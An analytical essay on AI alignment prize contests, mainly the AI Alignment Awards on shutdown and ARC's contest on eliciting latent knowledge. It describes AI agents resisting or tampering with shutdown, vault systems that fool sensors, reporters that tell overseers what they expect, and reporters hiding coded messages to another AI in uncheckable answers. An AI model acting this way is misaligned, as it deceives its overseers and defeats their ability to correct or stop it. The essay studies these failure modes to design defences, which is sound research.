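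Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably have written her research agenda much later or not at all, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. In hindsight she thought writing it had been worth the time regardless of the money. The essay explains why she chose the problems she works on. In 2023 the organisation ALTER offered a $50,000 prize for the best contribution to the agenda.

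For the other two, the evidence points the other way. Everitt and Hutter had won with the 67-page paper that was already in progress. Below the second round's results, Christiano defended the award by saying that he wanted a world where people who do good alignment work have plenty of money. Turner won second prize in the third round for two posts on whitelisting, a forerunner of AUP in which the agent may cause only approved kinds of change. He had developed the idea in his spare time, first for an application to a research centre and then for a statistics course. He had thought of its core within an hour of starting to think about the problem.

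The prize seems to have done more to get people to write up existing ideas than to produce new ones. Garrabrant and Kosoy already had most of what they needed. The prize still made a difference, since other researchers can't use an unpublished taxonomy, and this suggests that a modest prize is most useful for researchers with unpublished material. However, the testimony comes from people who had just received money from the organisers and liked them.

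The prize also had some effect on people who hadn't won. One amateur said that it had prompted real effort on alignment because it was a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from ordinary readers, and that the money had nothing to do with it. Someone else considered writing more for the prize but never did.

### Why the organisers stopped

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize in January 2019 because participation had fallen from round to round. Slepnev, who had suggested stopping, said it wasn't fun to work on a project that wasn't growing and he had no good ideas for changing that. He thought the prize offered too little prestige, that nobody would do good work just for a chance at $5,000, and that much larger sums would cause other problems. The main burden of running the prize was the time it took the organisers.

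To explain the decline, readers suggested that the novelty had worn off and that newcomers gave up because the winning entries looked so polished. Some felt they were competing with salaried professionals who would have done the work anyway. One person had been preparing an entry for a fifth round, which never took place.

The most persuasive commenter blamed the organisers' impatience. Good ideas may take six months to develop, and a researcher will start on one only if they trust that the prize will still exist when they finish. On this view, the organisers earn that trust by paying established people for the first year, and new people appear later. The Alignment Prize announced each round separately and closed after 14 months, so it was not a test of this theory. Others wanted to split the prize into a prestigious award for the best work and a continuous one for people without funding,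 with any salary or grant for the work deducted from the payment. By the end of the discussion, there was some support for dropping competition altogether for beginners, because they need small, steady rewards and a mentor.

### The AI Alignment Awards

A later contest, described in *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022), was aimed mainly at people who had never done alignment research. Its organisers explicitly wanted to find promising researchers, as well as to raise awareness and make progress. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, funded it. The advertised top prize was $100,000, though the organisers warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000.

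The organisers also asked about two specific problems rather than alignment as a whole. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Entrants could suggest ways to prevent, detect or predict it, or supply new examples. The shutdown problem is how to ensure that people can turn off a powerful AI that might have reasons to resist. For this problem, the organisers welcomed solutions, sharper definitions and newly discovered difficulties, but anyone proposing a solution had to describe how it might fail.

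Each entry was a 500-word essay, with supplementary material allowed. Students and junior researchers screened the entries and passed the better ones to senior judges. An outdated set of rules, which the organisers had left online by mistake, gave half the marks for explaining how an idea addressed the problem, a quarter for understanding the problem and a quarter for being clear about the idea's limitations. A quarter is an unusually large share for being clear about limitations, and it suits a field where almost every proposal is partial. The same rules contradicted the website on the length, the deadline and the number of entries allowed, which probably confused newcomers. The organisers later moved the deadline from March to May 2023.

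The organisers received 118 submissions and made 12 awards: seven larger prizes and five honourable mentions of $1,000 (though they listed six people for these). The final judges were Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, all alignment researchers.

| Winner | Award | Idea | Judge's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal misgeneralisation** | | | |
| Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | A mathematical account of how an AI latches on to the causes of its intended goal | Wentworth: unusually strong grasp of the issue, but not a promising proposal |
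| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | Explaining a model through a series of simpler versions that people can test exhaustively | Ngo: rough, with ideas worth pursuing |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | Predicting what people want from the way some of their values serve others | Wentworth: interesting and new to him, with little technical development |
| **Shutdown** | | | |
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Agents with no preference about when they shut down | Soares: a great start, but needs condensing |
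| Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | A proof that two desirable conditions conflict | Soares: a useful tool for analysing proposals |
| Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen, with Ethan Perez | $6,000 | Using language models to write tests of language models | Ngo: gets automated testing started, though the tests are limited |
| Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | Making shutdown attractive because people will correct the agent's beliefs afterwards | Ngo: a step towards formalising an important case |

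The seven main prizes totaled $61,000, almost exactly what the Alignment Prize had paid over four rounds. The judges clearly didn't think they had found a solution to either problem. They paid Ruthenis $11,000 for understanding one part of the difficulty in a way few others did.

Wentworth, a judge, called de Font-Reaulx's prize-winning idea novel to him, but a reader then pointed to two earlier papers by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham on a similar scheme. Ringer and colleagues won a prize for a research project that had generated 154 sets of test questions, and hardly anyone would take on a project that large to enter an essay contest.

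### A winning answer to the shutdown problem

Thornley, a philosopher, asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He began by proving theorems that make this look difficult. Under fairly weak conditions, an agent that expects to do better with the button unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and one that expects to do better with it pressed will try to get them to press it. The agent leaves the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent, and a tiny change in payoffs can end that indifference. If an agent is indifferent between stopping at noon and stopping at six, an extra penny at six gives it a reason to keep people from pressing the button.

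Thornley then looked for a condition of the theorems that a designer could drop, and chose completeness. It says that if an agent has no preference between two options, slightly improving either one will make the agent prefer it. People often violate this condition. Someone who can't decide between becoming a nurse and a musician usually won't be swayed by an extra £10 a year for the musician. Thornley proposed designing an AI to lack a preference in this same way between any two futures in which it shuts down at different times. It would still have preferences between futures in which it shuts down at the same time, so it would try to work well for as long as it ran.

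To train such an agent, he suggested putting it in the same situation many times and rewarding it for balancing its choices between short and long runs. The reward formula in Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, develops this idea. Their agents collect coins in a small grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. For a coin of value $c$ in the $i$-th attempt, the agent gets

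$$r = \lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $a$ counts the earlier attempts in which it chose the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most coin value it could collect at that length and $\lambda$ is 0.9. After ten short runs in a row, another short run multiplies the reward by $0.9^{5}$, about 0.59, while a long run multiplies it by $0.9^{-5}$, about 1.69. The agent can't remember its earlier attempts, so it can't simply take turns. The best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time it has.

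Choosing at random in a grid is different from leaving an off-switch alone in the real world, where no action makes the time of shutdown certain. Thornley (2025) tries to connect the two in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these gaps will maximise its expected results while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is.

Suppose an agent can work normally, with an even chance that its operators stop it early. It will achieve 5 if they do and 10 if they don't. Or it can put some effort into blocking shutdown, which lowers these results to 4 and 9 but makes an early stop only 1 per cent likely. An ordinary maximiser compares $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7.5$ with $0.01 \times 4 + 0.99 \times 9 = 8.95$, and blocks the shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities and compares $5 + 10 = 15$ with $4 + 9 = 13$, so it works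 normally. Blocking shutdown would lower its result whether or not it was stopped early, and it doesn't count a better chance of running longer as a benefit.

### From contest entry to experiments

Thornley's entry, the best in the 500-word contest, depended heavily on its attachment. Soares liked how Thornley broke the problem into finer assumptions and argued about which to weaken, but he wanted a shorter piece and a much deeper look at what happens when an agent violates the standard axioms of rational choice. Thornley's 2024 rewrite, *The Shutdown Problem*, is shorter than the contest entry, though he still describes it as pretty long.

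Wentworth, one of the judges, and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences can end up worse off by their own standards. Such an agent might swap a good option for another when it has no preference between the two, and then swap that for a slightly worse version of the original. Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with theorems meant to show that these agents can avoid such losses, for example by remembering what they have given up and refusing to trade for something worse. But an agent that keeps doing this may gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which would undo the benefit. Readers of *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* discussed this risk, and one also doubted that a future AI would have a concept matching "shutdown button".

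*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, published by Thornley and colleagues in 2025, then reported experiments with simple agents trained in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues used more capable agents and tested them in 200 grids not seen in training. These agents collected coins 11 or 18 per cent more effectively than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm, if one counts only the coins available in the time each agent chose. Their randomness scored about 0.75 out of 1, which in a single grid would mean choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time. A language model given similar choices in words did better, scoring 0.96.

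A post about *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a harder test, in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. That is a large improvement in a situation the models hadn't trained on. Still, the kind of agent Thornley describes would never make that trade, and a 30 per cent chance of tampering with shutdown would be alarming in a powerful system.

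Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions both Thornley's theorem and his remedy. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong, which gives an agent with some concern for people's wishes a reason to comply that the theorem leaves out. He compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. He also thinks the remedy gives up too much. An agent trained as Thornley suggests would choose to shut down three steps earlier half the time, however many more coins it could collect by staying on.

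Thorstad's complaint about lost usefulness seems right for tasks where everyone would be happy for the agent to carry on. It is weaker where the aim is for people to decide when the agent stops. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness isn't the everyday one. They chose it because an agent that collects the most coins overall has to prefer longer runs.

Snyder, another winner of the same contest, had already described part of this drawback by proving that no agent can always satisfy two conditions without having circular preferences. The first is that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent chooses the one with the better expected result. The second is that if one action is better both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent chooses that one. Thornley's agent satisfies the second condition, so it has to break the first. Suppose that shutdown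 is 90 per cent likely whatever the agent does. One action achieves 10 if shutdown happens and nothing otherwise, for an expected result of 9. The other achieves nothing if shutdown happens and 12 otherwise, for an expected result of 1.2. An agent that ignores the probabilities compares 10 with 12 and chooses the second action. Soares had predicted that Snyder's theorem would be useful for asking which condition a proposal gives up and whether giving it up is justified.

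Thornley has continued to work on the subject. He is a contact author of *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of AI agents at work into tests by inserting a request to shut down. This is a very good outcome for an organiser who wanted to find new researchers, though Thornley might have done the same work without the $16,000.

### Whom the panel convinced

When the contest opened, a machine-learning researcher complained in the comments on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* that the panel looked very weird to people in the field. By a quick count, the four judges then listed had one first-author paper between them at the top machine-learning conferences. The researcher did not doubt that the judges could assess the entries well, but thought outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars and couldn't find one senior scientist to take its ideas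 seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, agreed that large prizes, subjective criteria and a close-knit panel would look fishy to established researchers, even if the judging was fair.

A researcher who had worked on corrigibility for years also objected that this was an essay contest, and that calling it a research contest might offend actual researchers. The researcher added that two of the judges were associated with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, so more modest proposals might not get a fair hearing. The researcher considered the technical side of the problem mostly solved and volunteered to join the panel.

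The organisers replied that they had picked the panel from the few people who had thought hard about these two problems, and that established researchers weren't the main audience. They agreed that precise criteria and a more varied panel would be better, other things being equal. But they thought nobody had yet stated the core problems of alignment precisely enough for exact criteria. The machine-learning researcher who had first complained remained unconvinced and guessed that more than 60 per cent of colleagues in the same laboratory would react badly.

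The organisers had a good answer to the criticism of their criteria. Thornley and Snyder both won money partly for making the shutdown problem more precise, and a marking scheme that could score their entries exactly would have had to contain much of what they contributed. The same answer was a weaker defence of the panel, because a well-known professor can also judge an essay on a vague problem, and the machine-learning researcher had offered to suggest better-known judges.

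### Paying people to change the funder's mind

Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, the AI Worldviews Contest, had a different purpose. It sought new considerations that could change the organisation's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Such essays are easier for a panel to judge than an alignment proposal, because a funder can usually tell whether an essay has changed its views, whereas nobody could yet say whether Thornley's agents would be safe.

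*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that 135 people or teams entered and six won a total of $225,000. Several winners argued that the funder was too worried. One put the chance that an AI would turn out deceptive by default at under 1 per cent, and another inferred from financial markets that investors didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years.

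The judges rewarded some essays whose conclusions they still rejected, because those essays argued clearly and a clear argument is easier for others to answer. Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners, and he did not report whether any entry had changed the funder's estimates. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 forecasting tournament about threats to human survival. Nobody had entered the report in the contest, but Open Philanthropy considered it the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

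## Stating a problem so that a counterexample can defeat an entry

The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards thought that nobody had stated the core problems of alignment precisely enough for exact judging criteria. Earlier in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had tried to get around this problem in its contest on eliciting latent knowledge. ARC couldn't say exactly what a correct solution would look like, but it could list the situations in which every known proposal fails and ask for a proposal that survives all of them.

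### The diamond in the vault

The problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long technical report that ARC had published the month before the contest. In its example, an AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors, traps and other devices that its owners can't work out how to combine them, so they leave this to the AI and watch the room through a camera.

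The main part of the system is a predictor that takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video should look best to people.

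A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera produces as good a video as one that stops the thief. The owners could install more cameras, but a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every camera. Christiano and colleagues also thought that depending on an arms race with one's own security system was unnecessarily dangerous.

The predictor already contains the information the owners need. It can't reliably predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft unless it has calculated, in some form, that the picture will be there. This information is the model's latent knowledge, and the problem of getting the model to report it is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the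 reporter answered "no", the owners could reject the plan without understanding how the theft would happen.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any theft or tampering is obvious on video. They would then adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs, and hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

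Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If a thief walks out with the diamond in full view, both answer "no". If the thief also leaves a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator still answers "no", but the human simulator answers "yes".

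To make the difference precise, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables linked by probabilities, so that learning the value of one variable changes the probabilities of others. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's network might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator checks which points contain the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator copies only the video and the actions into the person's network, then does all its reasoning there.

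Suppose that training counts a reporter's mismatches with the owners' labels. For a reporter $r$ and a set of training cases $D$, the count is

$$L(r)=\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\,[\,r(x)\neq y(x)\,],$$

where $r(x)$ is the reporter's answer in case $x$, $y(x)$ is the owners' label, and the bracket counts 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. If the owners label every case correctly, both reporters score zero and the data give no reason to prefer either. If videos fool the owners in 20 cases out of 10,000, the direct translator has 20 mismatches and the human simulator has none, so training favours the human simulator. Perfect labels are therefore the best the owners can hope for, and even then the honest reporter only ties.

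The same thing can happen with an ordinary chatbot. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) uses the example of a language model that people train by marking its answers right or wrong. If the markers are mistaken about an answer, the rule "say what the markers believe" fits their marks better than "tell the truth".

### Builder and breaker

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes searching for failure stories. The ELK report turns this search into a game between a builder and a breaker, although the same researchers can play both parts.

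The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor and the people reason in it. The builder then says which reporter they hope to get in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training might produce instead. The builder can then argue that the case is contradictory, or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If this argument works, the breaker has to find another case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

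A breaker wins only by describing a clear failure. The question must be about something concrete that both people and the model understand, and the model must give a plainly wrong answer even though it has worked out the right one. For example, the predictor may forecast the video correctly because it has calculated that a convincing fake will replace the diamond, while the reporter answers that the diamond is still there. A dispute about whether a recut diamond is still the same diamond wouldn't count.

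This restriction lets ARC work on the problem without a formal definition of what a model knows, which ARC admits it lacks. Every proposal up to that point had failed in some case where no one would seriously doubt that the model knew better. Christiano and colleagues would consider it significant progress if people ever had to argue about what the model "really" knew.

They also leave out most details of the strategy and the test case, as a mathematician might leave out the routine steps of a proof, but either side can ask for more detail.

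### A strategy broken twice

Training on easy cases fails because all the labels come from people who have only seen the video and the list of actions. The builder next proposes having a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to fool colleagues who are watching. The operator supplies the labels because they know what really happened.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9 to hide a theft. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and decides that the diamond is safe. If observers think of three flaws at random, they will consider the right one only 3 per cent of the time. A reporter that imitates an observer will therefore give many wrong answers in training, and the direct translator will score better.

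The breaker replies with a more thorough human simulator. This reporter checks for all 100 flaws, as an ideally patient person would, so it detects flaw 9 and matches the operator's label. But it still uses only what people understand. If the AI running the vault later exploits a 101st flaw that depends on an undiscovered fact about transistors, the reporter will output that the diamond is safe.

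To repair the strategy, the builder gives people AI assistants that can run experiments and explain the results. The operator can then learn about the 101st flaw and use it in training, where the thorough simulator will miss it. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, a big concession because nobody knows how to guarantee their honesty.

The breaker's second counterexample is that explaining to people everything the predictor has learned may take much more computing than training it did. Engineers train the predictor by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's numbers to improve its predictions. This works even if no one can explain what the network has learned. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain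 why each protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more computing to train.

ARC wants a solution that costs only slightly more than training an unsafe system, because otherwise developers who skip the safety work could outcompete those who do it. The assistants therefore have to stop when the budget runs out. If the predictor has learned about a 102nd flaw that the assistants haven't had time to explain, a reporter that simulates well-assisted people will pass every test in training and miss the tampering later.

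According to a reply in the contest's discussion, training the reporter might cost roughly 10 per cent as much as training the predictor, so doubling that to 20 per cent would be tolerable. Forcing the predictor itself to reason in human concepts could make it much worse at predicting, which would be a far greater loss.

### Looking inside the reporter

After several rounds like this, ARC suspected that better training data would never be enough. A builder could instead penalise a reporter for the way it computes its answers, so that training looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

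$$L(r)+\lambda C(r),$$

where $C(r)$ measures some suspicious property and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the direct translator and the human simulator match the labels equally well, $C(r)$ decides between them.

One candidate for $C(r)$ is complexity. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary. If the human simulator has a complexity of 100 and the dictionary 10, the penalty favours honesty. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts get stranger, and if its complexity reaches 1,000, the same penalty favours the human simulator.

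The report takes other penalties through the same process:

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this should favour honesty | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Using a lot of computing | The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | The predictor is so large that looking things up takes longer than simulating a person |
| Relying on the predictor's final results | The predictor works out that a theft has happened before it works out the whole video | A thief hides all the evidence and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice, so what people will believe is settled before the truth is |
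| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary for one predictor should produce gibberish with another | A human simulator recognises its own predictor and deliberately talks nonsense with any other |

The last failure requires a predictor with a short description, because otherwise the human simulator would need too much memory to recognise it. Even an enormous predictor can have a short description, just as a simulation of trillions of atoms can follow a few simple laws.

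Some counterexamples were weaker than others. ARC admitted that someone might find questions that are hard for a simulated person to answer but easy to look up, in which case penalising computation would work after all. It was also unsure about penalising answers that are inconsistent across similar situations, such as when a reporter mentions tampering only in the situation where people could have seen it. A human simulator could try to look consistent, but that might be harder than telling the truth.

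### What an entry had to do

To win, an entrant had to describe a training strategy that handled every counterexample on the Alignment Research Center's list. The strategy didn't have to solve ELK, as long as the breaker would need to say something new about the world to defeat it.

The announcement condensed the counterexamples into nine features of a difficult world, and an entry had to work in a world with all nine. Several features come from the failed penalties. Others concern the tampering, which may look innocent to people, may stay hidden whatever actions follow, and may have nothing recognisable in common with the tampering people can detect. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible or couldn't occur together.

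Any proposal that met this standard would receive $5,000. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered before that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it had already considered, new counterexamples, and entries that clarified the problem. The largest award it made was $20,000. People could submit several proposals, but ARC guaranteed them only the prize for their best one.

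ARC asked for enough detail that it could see how to carry out the proposal. It accepted a vague idea if the entrant also supplied a counterexample that defeated every version of it. ARC advised anyone proposing a penalty to construct at least one concrete case with all nine features and confirm that the penalty was lower for the direct translator in that case. This is good advice for such a contest, because entrants can find a flaw themselves before a judge reads the proposal.

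ARC could add counterexamples to the list while people were still working on their entries. It gave retroactive prizes to David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000) for earlier proposals, and added the counterexamples that defeated them. If several entrants sent similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with credit and a counterexample, and later entries had to survive that counterexample too. This kept ARC from paying repeatedly for one idea, but it also meant that a counterexample newly posted in a comment could defeat a nearly finished entry. Entrants could reduce this risk by emailing an outline, and ARC would try to tell them whether it was likely to qualify.

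The timetable also changed. ARC first said that it would judge entries as they arrived until the end of January, but might stop earlier or later depending on how many it received. One reader quoted this in ARC's comment section and said it made them much more hesitant to start, because the contest might close before they finished. The final deadline was 15 February. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated everything it had received before 14 January as a first batch, and said it might still consider a promising proposal emailed after the contest.

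Entering didn't necessarily take long. One person reported spending about five hours getting to know the ELK report and then one hour coming up with a proposal and a counterexample to it. A mathematics prize for a complete proof could hardly attract entries produced that quickly. The ELK prize could because it asked for one more move in a game of proposals and counterexamples instead of a solution.

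### What was easy to judge, and what wasn't

The list made it fairly easy to reject an entry. A judge could imagine a world with the nine features and ask whether the human simulator would still do at least as well in training as the direct translator. If it would, the entry failed. Two judges could agree on this even if they disagreed about how to solve ELK.

Disputes were also easier to settle because the builder had the burden of proof, as the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* made explicit. For example, one reader of the contest announcement suggested testing the reporter with a series of evaluators, each harder to fool than the last, and punishing every deception until the reporter learned never to deceive anyone. The reply was that the reporter might instead learn to imitate the best evaluator people could ever provide. It would then score perfectly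 and still hide whatever that evaluator couldn't discover. The reader objected that the reporter would never have seen this evaluator. This objection wasn't enough, because models often learn things nobody has shown them, and the reader had no argument that training would avoid this outcome.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found it harder to decide whether a counterexample was new. Some entrants proposed penalising a reporter for each of the predictor's internal values that it read. This fails when a reporter needs fewer values to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true. In the listed counterexample to relying on late results, working out what people will believe takes less time than working out what is true. ARC wrote that the two counterexamples were technically different but had identical structure, so it wasn't clear whether such an entry deserved a prize.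 Most of these entries contained other ingredients that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat, so ARC did not have to decide.

ARC also had to judge whether a new counterexample relied on a substantive extra assumption. Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, reasoning that true answers are more useful. But the reporter could hide a message to the other AI in its choice of words while telling people whatever they expected to hear. ARC thought that a reporter could almost always do this, so it judged that the counterexample needed no substantive extra assumption. Entries that this counterexample defeated got at most an honourable mention and $1,000.

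Some entrants had blocked this trick by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers and checking that its answers were consistent. To defeat these entries, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could still hide a message in answers that people couldn't check, such as claims about the far side of the Moon. Twenty such yes-or-no answers are enough to send any one of about a million messages ($2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$). ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently in general, so it counted this as a substantive new assumption and paid these entrants full prizes.

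That was a sensible place to draw the line, but the published rules didn't determine it, and where it fell was worth at least $4,000 to an entrant. Astral Codex Ten describes ARC's aim as maximising the number of pessimistic assumptions needed before a method can fail, but assumptions are hard to count. "The reporter can hide messages in answers that nobody can check" might be one assumption or two, one about the questions and the other about how much computing it takes to hide the messages.

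### Rejecting methods that might work

The most serious complaint about the test is that one far-fetched world can rule out a method that would work well in ours. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepted that the first strategy, training on easy questions, might produce an honest reporter in practice, but still rejected it. When someone suggested rewarding the predictor for using human concepts, the reply in ARC's discussion was that this might work if it reduced performance only slightly and developers agreed to avoid the riskier alternative, but that ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

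Some of the counterexamples involved very strange worlds. One group of proposals would have asked the predictor what a sensor would have shown if somebody had installed it. ARC's counterexamples included tiny machines that could fake the sound of a cracking egg and quickly make a yolk. ARC then offered a more realistic version in which the AI looks for sensors and tampers with all of them, so it would have tampered with the imaginary one too. One prize winner tried to rebut this argument. Even *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post that encouraged people to enter, called the situation contrived.

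Another reader asked whether a counterexample would still count if it was exponentially unlikely. Suppose someone proved that training produces a dishonest reporter with probability at most $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of adjustable values in the model. With only 1,000 values, the probability would be less than one in $10^{301}$. Rejecting such a method would be absurd, and the game lets the builder argue that a failure is implausible. But ARC gave no threshold below which a failure is too unlikely to count, and said that a strategy mustn't fail in a possible test case, however unlikely it is that a real predictor reasons as the case describes.

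Christiano and colleagues reply that a method which works on today's systems may stop working soon after AI becomes better than people at important tasks. There may be little warning and no time to develop a replacement. They also repeat Christiano's point that working on paper is quicker. If a developer uses a rejected method anyway, the counterexample shows what to watch for.

Their reply is a better reason to do the research than to reject an entry. Christiano gave only about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists. If none does, the most valuable proposals will be those that work under some realistic assumption, and under ARC's rules these could win only if they were interesting for another reason. An organiser could let entrants add an assumption about the world, as Christiano does in his own research. For instance, an entrant could assume that a predictor's concepts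 never become too complicated to translate efficiently. The organiser could then give credit for assumptions that can be tested on real models.

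## What the 197 ELK proposals contained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The average full prize was about $7,800, and roughly 72 per cent of the proposals won nothing.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries in two batches. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first batch contained 30 proposals from 25 people and earned $70,000 in prizes. Sam Marks won $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and an anonymous entrant called P won $10,000 each, Maria Shakhova won $5,000, and Hilton shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. ARC counted eight winners, though its list has only seven names. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he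 sat on ARC's board. He had never written his own machine-learning code and estimated he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem, so a determined non-specialist could compete.

Nobody won the $50,000 top prize, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had reserved for ideas it hadn't considered. ARC did find new ideas in several entries, but it presumably considered them details of approaches it already knew, or new approaches that weren't promising enough. Because the prize required novelty, the lack of a winner is better evidence of how novel the entries were than ARC's general praise for them.

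### The families of proposals

Almost every entrant was looking for a way to make training favour the honest direct translator over the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center sorted about 90 per cent of the submissions into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. The main ones were:

| Proposal | Winning entries listed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | 16 | The answers carry hidden messages |
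| Penalise reading too many of the predictor's internal values | 6 | Working out what people will believe takes fewer values than working out the truth |
| Train a sequence of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors | 3 | The predictor acquires a completely new way of predicting |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The best compression involves simulating a person |
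| Require the reporter to be continuous | 1 | A small change inside the predictor can stand for a big change in the world |
| Change one answer, rerun the predictor and check that the other answers still make sense | 1 | The reporter treats the change as a coded instruction and simulates a person's answers |
| Let the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning | None | The predictor invents a world containing a computer that runs the calculation it needs |
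| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Honourable mentions only | The reporter picks at random among the worlds that fit the video |
| Penalise a reporter that could easily be turned into a model of people's beliefs | Honourable mentions only | The reporter is a human simulator scrambled so that nothing else can reuse it |

The list has 29 winning entries, not 32, and doesn't match the payments exactly. Viteri is missing, and Karnofsky appears twice although he couldn't be paid.

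Several people suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a person predict the rest of the video. This favours the human simulator, because its answers describe a world that works as the person expects. Others suggested training many reporters and keeping the ones that agreed with each other, but if training tends to produce human simulators, most of the agreement will be among them.

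The scrambled simulator led to an argument about how extreme a counterexample can be. ARC pointed out that many cryptographers think a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that nobody can do anything with it except run it. One entrant objected that known methods are absurdly inefficient. In 2017, obfuscating a function that only checked whether 32 bits were all ones produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. ARC replied that obfuscation adds at most a constant-factor overhead, while the direct translator can be more complex than the human simulator by any amount. This reply is valid under the contest's worst-case rules, but the entrant was probably right to doubt that ordinary training would produce such a program.

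### Useful answers and hidden messages

The most common winning idea starts with two cases in which the camera shows the same thing, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers in both cases and the direct translator doesn't, so the direct translator's answers contain information that nobody could get from the video.

A reporter rewarded only for varying its answers can vary them at random, so entrants added a second AI that was given the answers and a task. Usually the task was to guess the predictor's internal values, but in some entries it was to predict later observations or defend the sensors. The more the answers helped the second AI, the higher the reporter's reward. One winning entry also made the predictor depend on the reporter, so that the predictor could make its forecast only by asking questions and using the answers.

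As the previous section explained, the reporter can defeat the basic version by hiding messages in its answers. It helps to see why a code would do better than the truth. Suppose there are ten questions that people can't check, and the true answer to each is "no" 95 per cent of the time. An honest answer then carries on average

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95-0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.29 \text{ bits},$$

so ten independent answers carry about 2.9 bits. If the reporter ignores the questions and uses "yes" and "no" as a code, the same ten answers can carry 10 bits about whatever the second AI most needs to know. Training would favour the code.

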